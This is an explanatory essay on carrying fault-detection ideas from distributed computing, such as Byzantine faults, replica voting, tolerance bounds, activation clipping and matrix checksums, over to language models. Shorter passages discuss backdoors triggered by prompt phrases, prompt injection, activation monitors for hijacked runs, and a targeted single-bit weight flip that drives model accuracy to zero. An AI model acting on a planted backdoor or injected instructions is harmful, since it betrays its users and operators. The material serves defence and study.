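# Fault detection from distributed computing applied to monitoring neural networks

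## What is a fault in distributed computing, and what would one be in a neural network?

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a common task by sending each other messages. Banks, search engines and aircraft controls rely on such systems, partly because the remaining machines can keep a service going when one breaks. Breakdowns are harder to deal with when nobody notices them, as when a machine keeps replying promptly and in the right format but some of its replies are wrong. Over several decades, engineers have developed tools for this problem. They run a computation twice and compare the results, attach checksums (short summaries that should match when computed in two different ways), replay logs, audit machines at random and take votes among machines.

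Large neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, run on many chips at once, so they can suffer the same faults as other distributed systems. They also have other problems. Someone may tamper with the stored numbers that make up a network. A company that sells access to one model may secretly run a cheaper one. An attacker may write an input that makes the network do what the attacker wants, even though every chip is working correctly. Whether fault detection methods from distributed computing can help with these problems depends largely on what counts as a fault.

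### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

In the 1990 tutorial *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. This definition depends on someone having written down what the component should do.

The mildest kind is the crash fault, in which a component stops sending anything. The machines waiting for it can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow, and can do little except set a deadline. Schneider therefore often assumes a fault that is easier to handle, in which a "fail-stop" component enters a state the others can recognise as failure before it stops.

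The Byzantine fault is at the other extreme. A component with this fault may send anything, including random values, values chosen to deceive, different values to different recipients, or values coordinated with those of other faulty components. The fault doesn't have to be malicious. A chip that occasionally multiplies two numbers wrongly without raising an error signal (engineers call this silent data corruption) also has a Byzantine fault. The category is useful because it assumes nothing about how the component misbehaves, so a design that copes with Byzantine faults also copes with every milder kind.

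*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "fault" for the cause, "error" for the incorrect part of the system's internal state, and "failure" for the moment when the user receives incorrect service. A damaged memory cell is a fault, the wrong number a program reads from it is an error, and a wrong bank balance on the screen is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the incorrect state or never uses it. A fault can also lie dormant until a particular input, the "activation pattern", makes it produce an error.

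### Detecting, masking and localizing

Detecting a fault means establishing that something has gone wrong. Masking it means hiding its symptoms so that users still get correct results. Localizing it means tracing the error to the device, layer, weight or other component that caused it. The literature often treats detection and localization as one task. *The Fault Detection Problem*, for instance, defines fault detection as identifying the faulty components so that someone can isolate and repair them. Separating the two is useful because they take different amounts of work.

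*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) gives a small example of the difference between detecting a fault and identifying the faulty machine. A trusted coordinator is training a machine-learning model with three worker machines, at most one of which is faulty. The coordinator needs the sum of three gradients, g₁ + g₂ + g₃ (a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model). Worker 1 sends g₁ + 2g₂, worker 2 sends g₃ − g₂, and worker 3 sends −g₁ − 2g₃. Any two of these messages are enough to compute the sum. For example, adding the first two gives g₁ + g₂ + g₃. If one message is wrong, the three ways of computing the sum no longer give the same result, so the coordinator detects a fault but cannot yet identify which worker caused it. To find out, it must assign each gradient to one more worker and take a majority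 vote.

Which of the three abilities matters depends on the damage. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argue in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that detection is often the better choice when people can undo the harm, but doesn't help when they can't, as when a fault deletes every copy of an important document. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a gradual loss of spare components until none remain, which is why practical systems usually mask and detect together.

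A detector can miss a fault or flag a healthy component. Haeberlen and colleagues ask for completeness (every fault whose effects a correct machine observes eventually produces evidence against some faulty machine) and accuracy (no valid evidence ever turns up against a correct machine). Statistical detectors rarely meet that standard, so researchers usually judge them by their false positive rate, the share of healthy cases they flag.

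### How many copies it takes

A replica is a second copy of a computation, run to compare with the first. Let f be the largest number of copies that can be faulty at once.

If at most f copies can be faulty, detecting a fault takes f + 1 copies. At least one of them must be correct, so they can't all give the same wrong answer. With f = 1, two copies are enough. If their outputs match, the output is right, and if they differ, one copy is faulty. This works only if the copies are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and the comparison is reliable.

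Masking f faults takes 2f + 1 copies and a vote, since the correct copies then outnumber the faulty ones. Schneider points out that a single voter is another component whose failure ruins the result. The usual remedy is to move the vote out to a component whose failure would be fatal anyway. One of his examples is an aircraft wing flap with 2f + 1 actuators, built to move in whichever direction most of them push.

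Machines that have no trusted coordinator and must agree by exchanging messages need at least 3f + 1 machines in total to tolerate f faulty ones. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), illustrate the problem with an army in which a commander orders an attack or a retreat, the lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and some of the officers are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

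If one of three officers is a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they follow a loyal commander's order. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant B reports hearing "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A cannot tell which. A has to obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. B, if loyal, has to do the same, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. With a fourth officer, each lieutenant has three reports and can follow the majority.

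The result assumes that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that a missing message can be detected. It also depends on the messages being unsigned, so that B can misreport what the commander said. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

| Aim | Copies needed for f faults | What has to hold |
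|---|---|---|
| Keep going after clean stops | f + 1 | Components give correct answers or stop in a way others can recognise |
| Detect wrong answers | f + 1 | Copies are deterministic and receive the same input; the comparison is reliable |
| Mask wrong answers | 2f + 1 | The same, plus a voter one can trust |
| Agree without a trusted party | 3f + 1 | Unsigned messages arrive intact from known senders; silence is noticeable |

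A detector does not require the machines to agree on anything, as Haeberlen and colleagues note, so the detection figure is consistent with the generals' result. The same numbers appear in neural network training. According to *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023), tolerating s workers that fail to answer takes s + 1 copies of each gradient computation, and tolerating s workers that answer wrongly takes 2s + 1.

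Checking only some of the work reduces the computation needed. In a second scheme from Gupta and Vaidya, the coordinator checks each round of training with probability q. A worker that corrupts its result with probability p in each round then escapes identification for t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − qp)ᵗ. If p and q are both one in ten, that is about 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. Some corrupted updates get through before the worker is identified. Training can tolerate them because later correct rounds can correct their effects, but there is no later round to correct a wrong answer that a user has already acted on.

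None of these replica counts is enough if more than f copies fail. Li and Mazières write in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols with 3f + 1 replicas guarantee nothing once more than f are faulty. A common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several replicas fail in the same way, can easily exceed that limit. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware parts fail independently. For persistent design flaws they call for separately designed versions, because identical copies all contain the same flaw. Replicas of a neural network have identical weights, so a flaw in the weights would be present in every replica.

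### What a transformer computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) describes the classic form, in which neurons are arranged in layers. Neuron j multiplies each output yᵢ of the previous layer by a weight wⱼᵢ, adds the products to get sⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢyᵢ, and applies a fixed function φ to give its output, φ(sⱼ). Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed while the network is in use. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every input.

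Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, the layer computes how relevant each earlier token is, then sums vectors derived from those earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. The second step is an ordinary network of neurons that works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, so (leaving out some rescaling) x becomes x + attention(x), and this new x then becomes x + neurons(x). The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

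Errors can spread through this layout in several ways. A wrong number that enters the residual stream in an early layer stays in the sum that later layers take as input, unless something cancels it. Attention can carry the error from one token's position to later ones. If the error changes which token the model outputs, that token becomes part of the input for every token generated after it.

### Which part is the component?

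Defining a fault in a neural network requires choosing which component can fail, whereas in a data centre it is usually obvious that the component is a networked machine. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui list several options: the machine hosting the whole network, a part of the network running on its own machine, or a single neuron. A neuron can crash, sending nothing (its neighbours read a zero), or turn Byzantine, sending an arbitrary value. They treat neurons as the processes of a distributed system, each failing independently. That fits hardware in which every neuron is a physical object. On a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks, a neuron is one entry in a big matrix, and a defective circuit can corrupt many entries together. The chip is then the more natural unit for the cause of a fault, and a layer is a convenient unit for comparison because it has a definite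 input and output.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating entire AI models as the possibly Byzantine nodes and having 3f + 1 of them vote, preferably models with different designs.

The specification depends on whether the component is a chip, a layer or a whole model. A chip should multiply and add correctly, and a layer should apply its weights to its input. Both specifications are precise enough to check. A whole model should give good and safe answers, but nobody has specified that in a form that a machine can check by recomputing and comparing results.

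### Why two healthy copies can differ

Counting replicas only works if correct copies give equal outputs, but rounding can make correct copies of a neural network give different ones. A computer stores a fractional number as a limited number of significant digits (the mantissa) and a scale (the exponent), and it rounds after every addition. The amount lost to rounding depends on the total so far, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

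Language models make this worse by using short number formats. A popular one, the 16-bit format bfloat16, covers about the same range of sizes as the 32-bit format FP32 but is less precise. It keeps 7 bits of mantissa, compared with 10 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and 23 in FP32. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 as well. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

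The order of additions can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, rules out the popular explanation that parallel parts of a chip finish in random order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, but the result changed when one row was multiplied alone instead of in a batch of 2,048. A busy server batches whatever requests happen to arrive, so the exact numbers behind one user's answer depend on how many other people are using the service. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds other causes, including how the software splits up long sums, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*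 (2026) explains that different chip designs may use different routines for the same multiplication, and that the multiplying circuits round differently from one generation to the next.

These differences start tiny but grow. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups (two GPU types, two or four GPUs, three batch sizes), always choosing the most probable token to avoid sampling randomness. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the set-ups of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the variation; on MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviations were 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in FP32. Outputs diverge when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, one run gave "know" a probability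 of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the texts differed from that token on.

This leaves two options for fault detection. The first is deterministic replay, which requires fixing the hardware, software and batching so that a correct second run reproduces the same bits, and then treats any difference as a fault. The second is to accept differences within a tolerance. A wider tolerance produces fewer false positives but misses more small corruptions.

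### Four cases

A random hardware error is the case closest to a fault in classical distributed computing. A manufacturing defect, wear or a stray particle makes a chip produce a wrong number. The specification is correct arithmetic. Nobody chose the error, so it has no tendency to escape detection when the chip's output is compared with another chip's.

A network whose weights have been altered may still do its arithmetic flawlessly. The fault is that somebody changed the stored weights after the developer set them, through a software break-in or by physical means. Avižienis and colleagues mention heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that open a security hole. The natural reference, meaning what the monitored computation is compared with, is a record of the original weights. That record can be trusted only as far as one can be sure it was made before the tampering.

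A dishonest provider may sell access to a named model but run a smaller or more heavily compressed one. This is a Byzantine fault in the full sense, with a motive to deceive. The customer sees neither the chips nor the weights, and whether an outsider can audit such a provider is a hard question. Differences in performance alone are weak evidence of dishonesty. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that identical models with published weights have performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in prompt formatting, number compression and serving software, as well as ordinary rounding.

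In all three cases, the network should have applied specific weights to a specific input with specific arithmetic. Someone with the weights, the input and enough computing power could rerun that computation and look for a difference.

Hijacked computation seems to be a different case, because an input or a backdoor redirects the run even though every operation follows the weights correctly. A backdoor is behaviour trained or written into the weights that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. Malicious inputs include prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model processes. Replicas running the same weights on the same input would all give the same hijacked answer, even on perfect hardware.

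Judged against the specification "apply these weights to this input", the network is working correctly, and the fault lies in what somebody specified. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault. The service complies with its written specification but is still unacceptable, and people may recognise the problem only from its consequences. A backdoor's trigger also fits their notion of an activation pattern, which activates a dormant fault. The detector that Haeberlen and colleagues propose has a corresponding limit. It replays a machine's inputs through a copy of the program the machine should be running, so its verdict is reliable only if that copy is valid.

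The tools may still be useful beyond this line, because the line may not be sharp. A backdoor written into the weights after release also alters them, so comparing them with the original file would expose it, even if nobody understood what it does. If the backdoor entered during training, there may be no clean original. But a run that the backdoor hijacks might still produce activations unlike those of ordinary runs, and a monitor could then check for departures from a normal range in place of the missing specification. A rare but innocent question can also produce unusual activations, so the case for such a monitor depends on how many hijacked runs it catches at a false positive rate its operators can accept.

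## How many faulty neurons can a network tolerate?

Even a single copy of a neural network has some redundancy, because it usually contains more neurons than its task requires. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui calculated how many faults this redundancy lets a network tolerate.

In this model, the neurons are processes that fail independently, and the synapses, the connections between neurons, are the channels. Messages travel layer by layer and arrive on time, and nobody retrains the network after a failure.

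The network approximates a target function F, whose values lie between 0 and 1. When every neuron works, the output is within ε′ of F for every input. Users need the output to be within ε of F, where ε is larger than ε′. The difference, ε − ε′, is the margin left for errors caused by faults. A network with the minimum number of neurons for accuracy ε can't tolerate even one crash.

### Crashes in a single layer

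Take a network with one layer of neurons, whose output is the weighted sum Σ wᵢyᵢ. Each neuron's output yᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and w_m is the largest weight in absolute value. A crashed neuron counts as sending 0. The proof that such a network tolerates f crashes if f ≤ (ε − ε′)/w_m takes three steps:

1. Losing neuron i changes the output by |wᵢ|yᵢ. This is at most w_m, since yᵢ is at most 1.
2. Losing f neurons therefore changes the output by at most f·w_m.
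3. The original output was within ε′ of F, so the damaged output is within ε′ + f·w_m. This is no more than ε as long as f ≤ (ε − ε′)/w_m.

Suppose ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.02 and w_m = 0.01. The margin is 0.08 and each crash uses up at most 0.01 of it, so the network tolerates any 8 crashes.

These three numbers aren't enough to guarantee that the network survives a ninth crash. In the worst case, nine neurons with weight 0.01 crash on an input for which each was sending almost 1, and the original error was 0.02 in the same direction, so the total error is almost 0.11. A particular network may survive more crashes, for instance if only a few of its weights are as large as w_m.

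Small weights let the network tolerate more faulty neurons, but it then needs more neurons in total. If F reaches 1 for some input, the network in the example must output at least 0.98 for that input. Each neuron adds at most 0.01, so the network needs at least 98 neurons.

### One Byzantine neuron

If nothing limits the value that a Byzantine neuron sends, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. If a Byzantine neuron in the last layer has a nonzero weight w and sends v, the output is R + wv, where R is the combined contribution of all the other neurons. Any v greater than (ε + |F(X) − R|)/|w| puts the output more than ε away from the correct value F(X). Adding neurons doesn't help, because the faulty one can always send a larger number.

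El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that a synapse can't transmit a value larger than some limit C, citing research on the limited capacity of biological synapses. Their formulas also use C as the largest possible error, which is slightly too small, because a neuron that sends −C when it should send 1 is wrong by C + 1. To be safe, the rest of this section uses C to mean the largest error.

The single-layer bound then becomes f ≤ (ε − ε′)/(C·w_m). In the example, the network still tolerates 8 Byzantine neurons if C is 1. If C is 10, a single Byzantine neuron can move the output by 0.1, which is more than the margin.

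### Errors that pass through several layers

In a deeper network, correct neurons pass on the errors they receive. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound on the total effect the Forward Error Propagation, or Fep:

Fep = C · Σₗ [ fₗ · K^(L−l) · w_m^(L+1) · Πₗ′ (Nₗ′ − fₗ′) · w_m^(l′) ]

The sum runs over all L layers. For each layer l, the product runs over the later layers l′, from l + 1 to L. The factors are:

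- **fₗ**, the number of faulty neurons in layer l, each adding an error of at most C.
- **K**, the Lipschitz constant of the activation function φ, which is the steepest slope φ has anywhere. A neuron whose input is off by d has an output that is off by at most K·d. This happens once in each later layer, which gives the power L − l.
- **w_m^(l′)**, the largest weight on the connections into layer l′, which scales the error on its way in.
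- **Nₗ′ − fₗ′**, the number of correct neurons in layer l′. In the worst case, all of them pass on the error in the same direction. The faulty ones are already counted in their own layer's term.
- **w_m^(L+1)**, the largest weight between the last layer and the output.

The network tolerates the faults if Fep is smaller than ε − ε′. This depends on how many neurons fail in each layer, because the network can tolerate a given number of faults in one layer but not in another.

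With no other faults, each later layer multiplies an error by up to K·N·w_m. The standard sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between 0 and 1, has K = 1/4. With 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.01, the factor is 0.25, so errors shrink at each later layer. If the largest weight is 0.1 instead, the factor is 2.5, and ten such layers can multiply an error by more than 9,000.

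The same reasoning also means the network need not wait for slow neurons. If it can tolerate f crashes in a layer, neurons in the next layer can compute their outputs once all but f of the signals have arrived, treating the missing ones as zeros.

### From the worst case to the average

Testing every possible failure is impractical even for a tiny network. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) imagine a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50, and each would need testing on every input. They instead estimate the average damage by replacing the largest weights in the Fep formula with average weights. They also give each layer its own limit Cₗ so that the formula covers ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.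 ReLU has no built-in maximum, so Cₗ depends on the network.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) studies networks in which each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p. The goal is a network in which crashes have at most a probability δ of adding ε or more to the loss. Even approximating the expected error is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for every network.

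Width can help because averaging over more neurons makes the loss from crashes less variable. Suppose the output is the average of n neurons that all send 1, and each crashes independently with probability p. Crashes reduce the output by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the mean loss is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.001. If the output depends on only one of those neurons, the mean loss is still 0.001, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the output drops to 0.

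The 2019 paper proves that wide networks behave like the first case if crashes are rare and neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The variance of the error then falls in proportion to 1/width, but the average error does not. Taking the median output of several copies of the network can reduce the remaining risk. If each copy misses its target less than a third of the time and the copies fail independently, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of copies. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the method required 20 copies to bring the failure probability down to 1 in 100,000.

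### Do the assumptions hold in a transformer?

This theory suits neuromorphic chips, in which every neuron is a physical part. Transformers running on GPUs fit it less well.

The assumption that faults are independent is the first to fail, because neurons on a GPU share circuits, and a damaged weight in memory affects every token until someone reloads it. A single cause can therefore produce as many faults as the network can tolerate.

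Transformer activations also have no useful upper limit, because their usual activation functions are unbounded and the only hard limit is the largest number the format can store. In FP16, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. The same flip in bfloat16, which has a longer exponent, gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and with C that large the bound guarantees nothing.

Attention also has no single Lipschitz constant K that covers all inputs, unless something else limits the activations. It multiplies activations by other activations, so the effect of an error in one depends on the size of the other. Even with K = 1, a plain network with 4,000 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1 would have a worst-case factor of 400 per layer.

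Normalization layers limit how large a faulty value can be, but they also shrink the correct values. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then applies learned scales. Before that scaling, no entry of a vector with n entries can exceed √n. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1 and a fault changes one of them to 32,768. The root mean square is then about 512. Normalization reduces the faulty entry to 64, but it also shrinks all the others to about 0.002, so the next step receives almost none of the original information. In a common design, the network normalizes only the copy of the residual stream that each step reads, so the faulty value stays in the stream and dominates the input to later layers too.

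### What random faults do in practice

In experiments, random faults do less damage than the worst case. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per run in three FP16 language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, and tested them on 13 sets of questions. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on mathematics and programming.

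The effect of a flip varies widely between bits, which the averages don't show. On a yes-or-no reading test, one model scored 84% without faults. Flips in the top exponent bit reduced this to 63%, while flips in any other position left it at 80% or more. Bfloat16 was the most fragile format tested.

Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last three or four layers reduced accuracy most, though on one test the difference was only a point or two. They think later layers partly correct earlier errors through activation functions and residual connections (the additions that form the residual stream). The Fep formula suggests the opposite pattern, because in its worst case an early error can grow in every later layer. That worst case requires errors to line up in the same direction at every step, which random errors rarely do.

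Random bit flips can still occasionally ruin a network. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which proposes a defence against altered weights, reports 500 trials that each flipped many random bits in a language model with 125 million weights. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined it. In the collapses that Liu and Chen traced, a single flip was enough to cause the damage, and the affected weight multiplied an activation about 30 times larger than its neighbours. This resembles the case in which the output depends on one neuron, and it violates the 2019 paper's assumption that neighbouring neurons do similar work.

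### A single bit can ruin a language model

Random faults rarely hit the worst possible place, but an attacker can aim for it. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested seven large language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. When the weights were stored in bfloat16, flipping one well-chosen bit reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and SST-2, which asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 77% to 0% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. Some models needed several flips when their weights were stored as 8-bit integers.

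The changed weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so checking for unusually large weights would not have revealed it.

This is compatible with the mild effects of random flips. Guo and colleagues found between 7 and 62 such bits for each model and test in bfloat16. They didn't test every bit, so there may be many more. But they found only about 40 on each test in Qwen3-14B, which has more than 200 billion bits, so a random flip would almost never hit one of the bits they found. These models still have a guaranteed tolerance of zero for deliberate changes.

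### Imposing the missing limit

Software can add the limit that transformers lack by clipping activations, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with a value inside it. If the correct activation lies between a and b, and clipping keeps the faulty one in the same range, the error can't exceed b − a, so we can use b − a as C for the clipped activations.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes an early version of the method. It first runs the network on sample data to record the normal range of values. It then adds limits after the activation functions and some other layers, because an error can grow between one activation function and the next. A narrower range stops more errors but reduces the accuracy of the fault-free network.

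Choosing the range is harder for language models. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *FT2* that recording it could take more than 200 hours on one GPU. Ranges recorded on the wrong kind of text spoiled between 1.1% and 1.8% of correct answers even when no fault was present. Without protection, a random single-bit fault spoiled about 0.9% to 3% of answers, so a badly chosen range can do about as much harm as the fault it guards against.

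FT2 instead records the range while the model generates the first token of each answer, then uses the doubled range as the limits for the remaining tokens. Without widening, the limits made the results worse than no protection. FT2 clips extreme values to the edge of the range instead of setting them to zero, because healthy language models rely on a few very large activations. It protects only layers whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without passing through an activation function or a scaling step that would shrink a large error.

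Sun and colleagues tested this method on seven language models with more than 11 million injected faults. It reduced the rate of wrong answers by about 93% on average and added 3.4% to the running time. They acknowledge that safety-critical uses may still need duplicate computations to eliminate these errors.

The first token has no range limits. Sun and colleagues found that faults at this stage did little harm once the software replaced invalid numbers, but they tested longer answers, which may begin with an unimportant word such as "the". Huang and colleagues found the first token especially vulnerable on multiple-choice questions, where it is often the whole answer, so the lack of limits may matter more than Sun and colleagues' results suggest.

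Clipping inside attention also adds less overhead than duplication. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports an average overhead of 14.3% for restricting values there in medium-sized models, compared with 62.5% for a method based on running computations twice.

### Training a network to expect faults

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui made no assumptions about how the network was trained. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) instead trained thousands of language models, with 8 million to 930 million weights, on simulated hardware that kept making errors. The simulated chip checks its arithmetic after every four multiplications by comparing remainders. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues. This turns a Byzantine fault into something like a crash, which is much easier for the network to tolerate.

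Models trained without faults did badly on this hardware, and at high enough fault rates, training them on more text made them worse. McCourt and colleagues measured the useful capacity of models trained with faults as the size of an ordinary model that would perform equally well on perfect hardware. As models grew, this capacity first fell as a share of their actual size, then began to rise again.

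They suspect that large models learn an efficient error-correcting code, and that the benefit continues at commercial scale. This is still a conjecture, since commercial models can be a hundred times larger than the biggest one they trained. The experiment introduced faults only into matrix multiplications, so the results don't show that a model can learn to tolerate faults in normalization, activation functions or additions to the residual stream.

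### Tolerating a fault without noticing it

All these bounds limit how much damage a network can absorb, but they are little help in detecting it. In the single-layer example, eight neurons can crash while the output stays as accurate as users need. Someone who watches only the output may notice nothing, even though one more crash could break the guarantee. A tolerant network can thus gradually lose its redundancy unnoticed, which is the danger Avižienis and colleagues saw in masking.

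A tolerance bound could still help set a detector's threshold, because an error too small to use up the margin ε − ε′ may not need an alarm. But the worst-case formula is usually too pessimistic for this in deep networks, because with a factor of 400 per layer, even an ordinary rounding error in an early layer would appear dangerous.

Clipping comes closer to detection, since software can record each value it clips. But the record would include some large activations that are correct and miss wrong values of ordinary size. A detector has to compare the result with something computed in another way to find such errors.

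## Can a checksum reveal a wrong matrix multiplication?

Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip, but training runs that use thousands of chips encounter it regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 54-day period in which Meta, training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption. It also cites Google's estimate that such an event happened every week or two during Gemini's training. At Meta, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and silent corruption in GPUs accounted for only about 1.4% of those failures, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

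These figures include only corruption that someone noticed and traced to the hardware, so the true rate is probably higher. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that training pushes chips so hard that it may also activate hidden defects that a manufacturer's stress tests would probably miss. The error-correcting codes that protect computer memory don't help, because these errors arise while the chip is calculating.

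Matrix multiplication is the obvious place to look for such errors because it makes up most of a transformer's computation and can be checked without repeating it.

### How the check works

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced a way to check matrix multiplication with checksums, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. Let e be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by e adds up each of its rows. In exact arithmetic (AB)e = A(Be), so there are two ways to find the row sums of C. We can add up each row of C directly, or we can add up each row of B and multiply A by the resulting column, which doesn't use C. If the results differ in exact arithmetic, there was an error in either the original multiplication or the check.

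Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a faulty chip returns 58 instead of 50.

- **Rows:** Be is (11, 15), so A(Be) is (1·11 + 2·15, 3·11 + 4·15) = (41, 93). The rows of the faulty product add up to 41 and 101, so the second row is 8 too high.
- **Columns:** The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72). The columns of the faulty product add up to 62 and 80, so the second column is also 8 too high.

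The row sums alone are enough to detect the error. With the column sums, the software can also locate it at row 2, column 2. Subtracting 8 then restores the correct value.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that can locate an error using only row sums. It adds a second checksum, which multiplies each entry in a row by its column number before adding them. For the faulty row this gives 43 + 2·58 = 159 instead of 143, a difference of 16. Dividing that by 8, the difference in the ordinary row sum, gives 2, the number of the faulty column.

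This method can locate an error only if it is the only one in its row. Several errors can also cancel out. If 43 became 51 and 50 became 42, the second row would still add up to 93, although the column sums would be wrong. Four errors of equal size at the corners of a rectangle, with alternating signs, would pass both checks. A defective chip is very unlikely to produce that pattern, but an attacker who could change the results might create it on purpose.

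The check also can't detect errors already present in A or B. If the 8 in B had changed to a 9 in memory before the check, both calculations would use the 9 and their results would agree. Detecting a changed weight requires a checksum made before the change.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 69 billion steps and the row check about 50 million, less than a thousandth as many. The check increases the running time by a larger fraction than that. As Huang and colleagues note, the speed of a language model often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, and checksums add to the reading. Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 12% for protected multiplications on a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, which is still much less than the slowdown from running everything twice.

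### Telling errors from rounding

When the matrices contain whole numbers, any difference between the two sums means an error. Rounding fractions usually makes the sums differ slightly even on a chip that works correctly, so the check needs a threshold above which a difference counts as an error.

The classical threshold comes from a mathematical bound on rounding errors. The bound is proportional to Ku, where K is the number of products that the chip adds up for each entry, and u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. It holds only if Ku is at most 0.01. Ma and colleagues calculate Ku for K = 4,096, the length of the vectors in their model. In FP32, Ku is about 0.0005, which is within the limit. In bfloat16, u is 1/128, so Ku is 32, which is 3,200 times the limit, and the bound no longer holds. When Ma and colleagues tried the formula in bfloat16, it flagged healthy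 machines.

Actual rounding errors are much smaller than this suggests. Gao and colleagues explain that chips typically multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in FP32, and round to 16 bits only at the end. In their bfloat16 measurements, the two routes differed by at most about 0.8%, however long the sums were. A threshold based on measurements can therefore work where the classical one fails.

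If the software compares the sums before the final rounding rather than after it, it can detect differences about 1,000 times smaller, but this requires changing the chip's multiplication routine. A detection system called AEGIS also uses a mixed-precision checksum.

### A test on machines with real defects

Most studies of checksums introduce artificial errors. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 defective nodes (servers containing several AI chips) that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They added the row check to every linear layer of a transformer (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) and trained the model in FP32 so that the classical threshold was valid. The check raised frequent alarms on only one node, Node 14, and few or none on the others.

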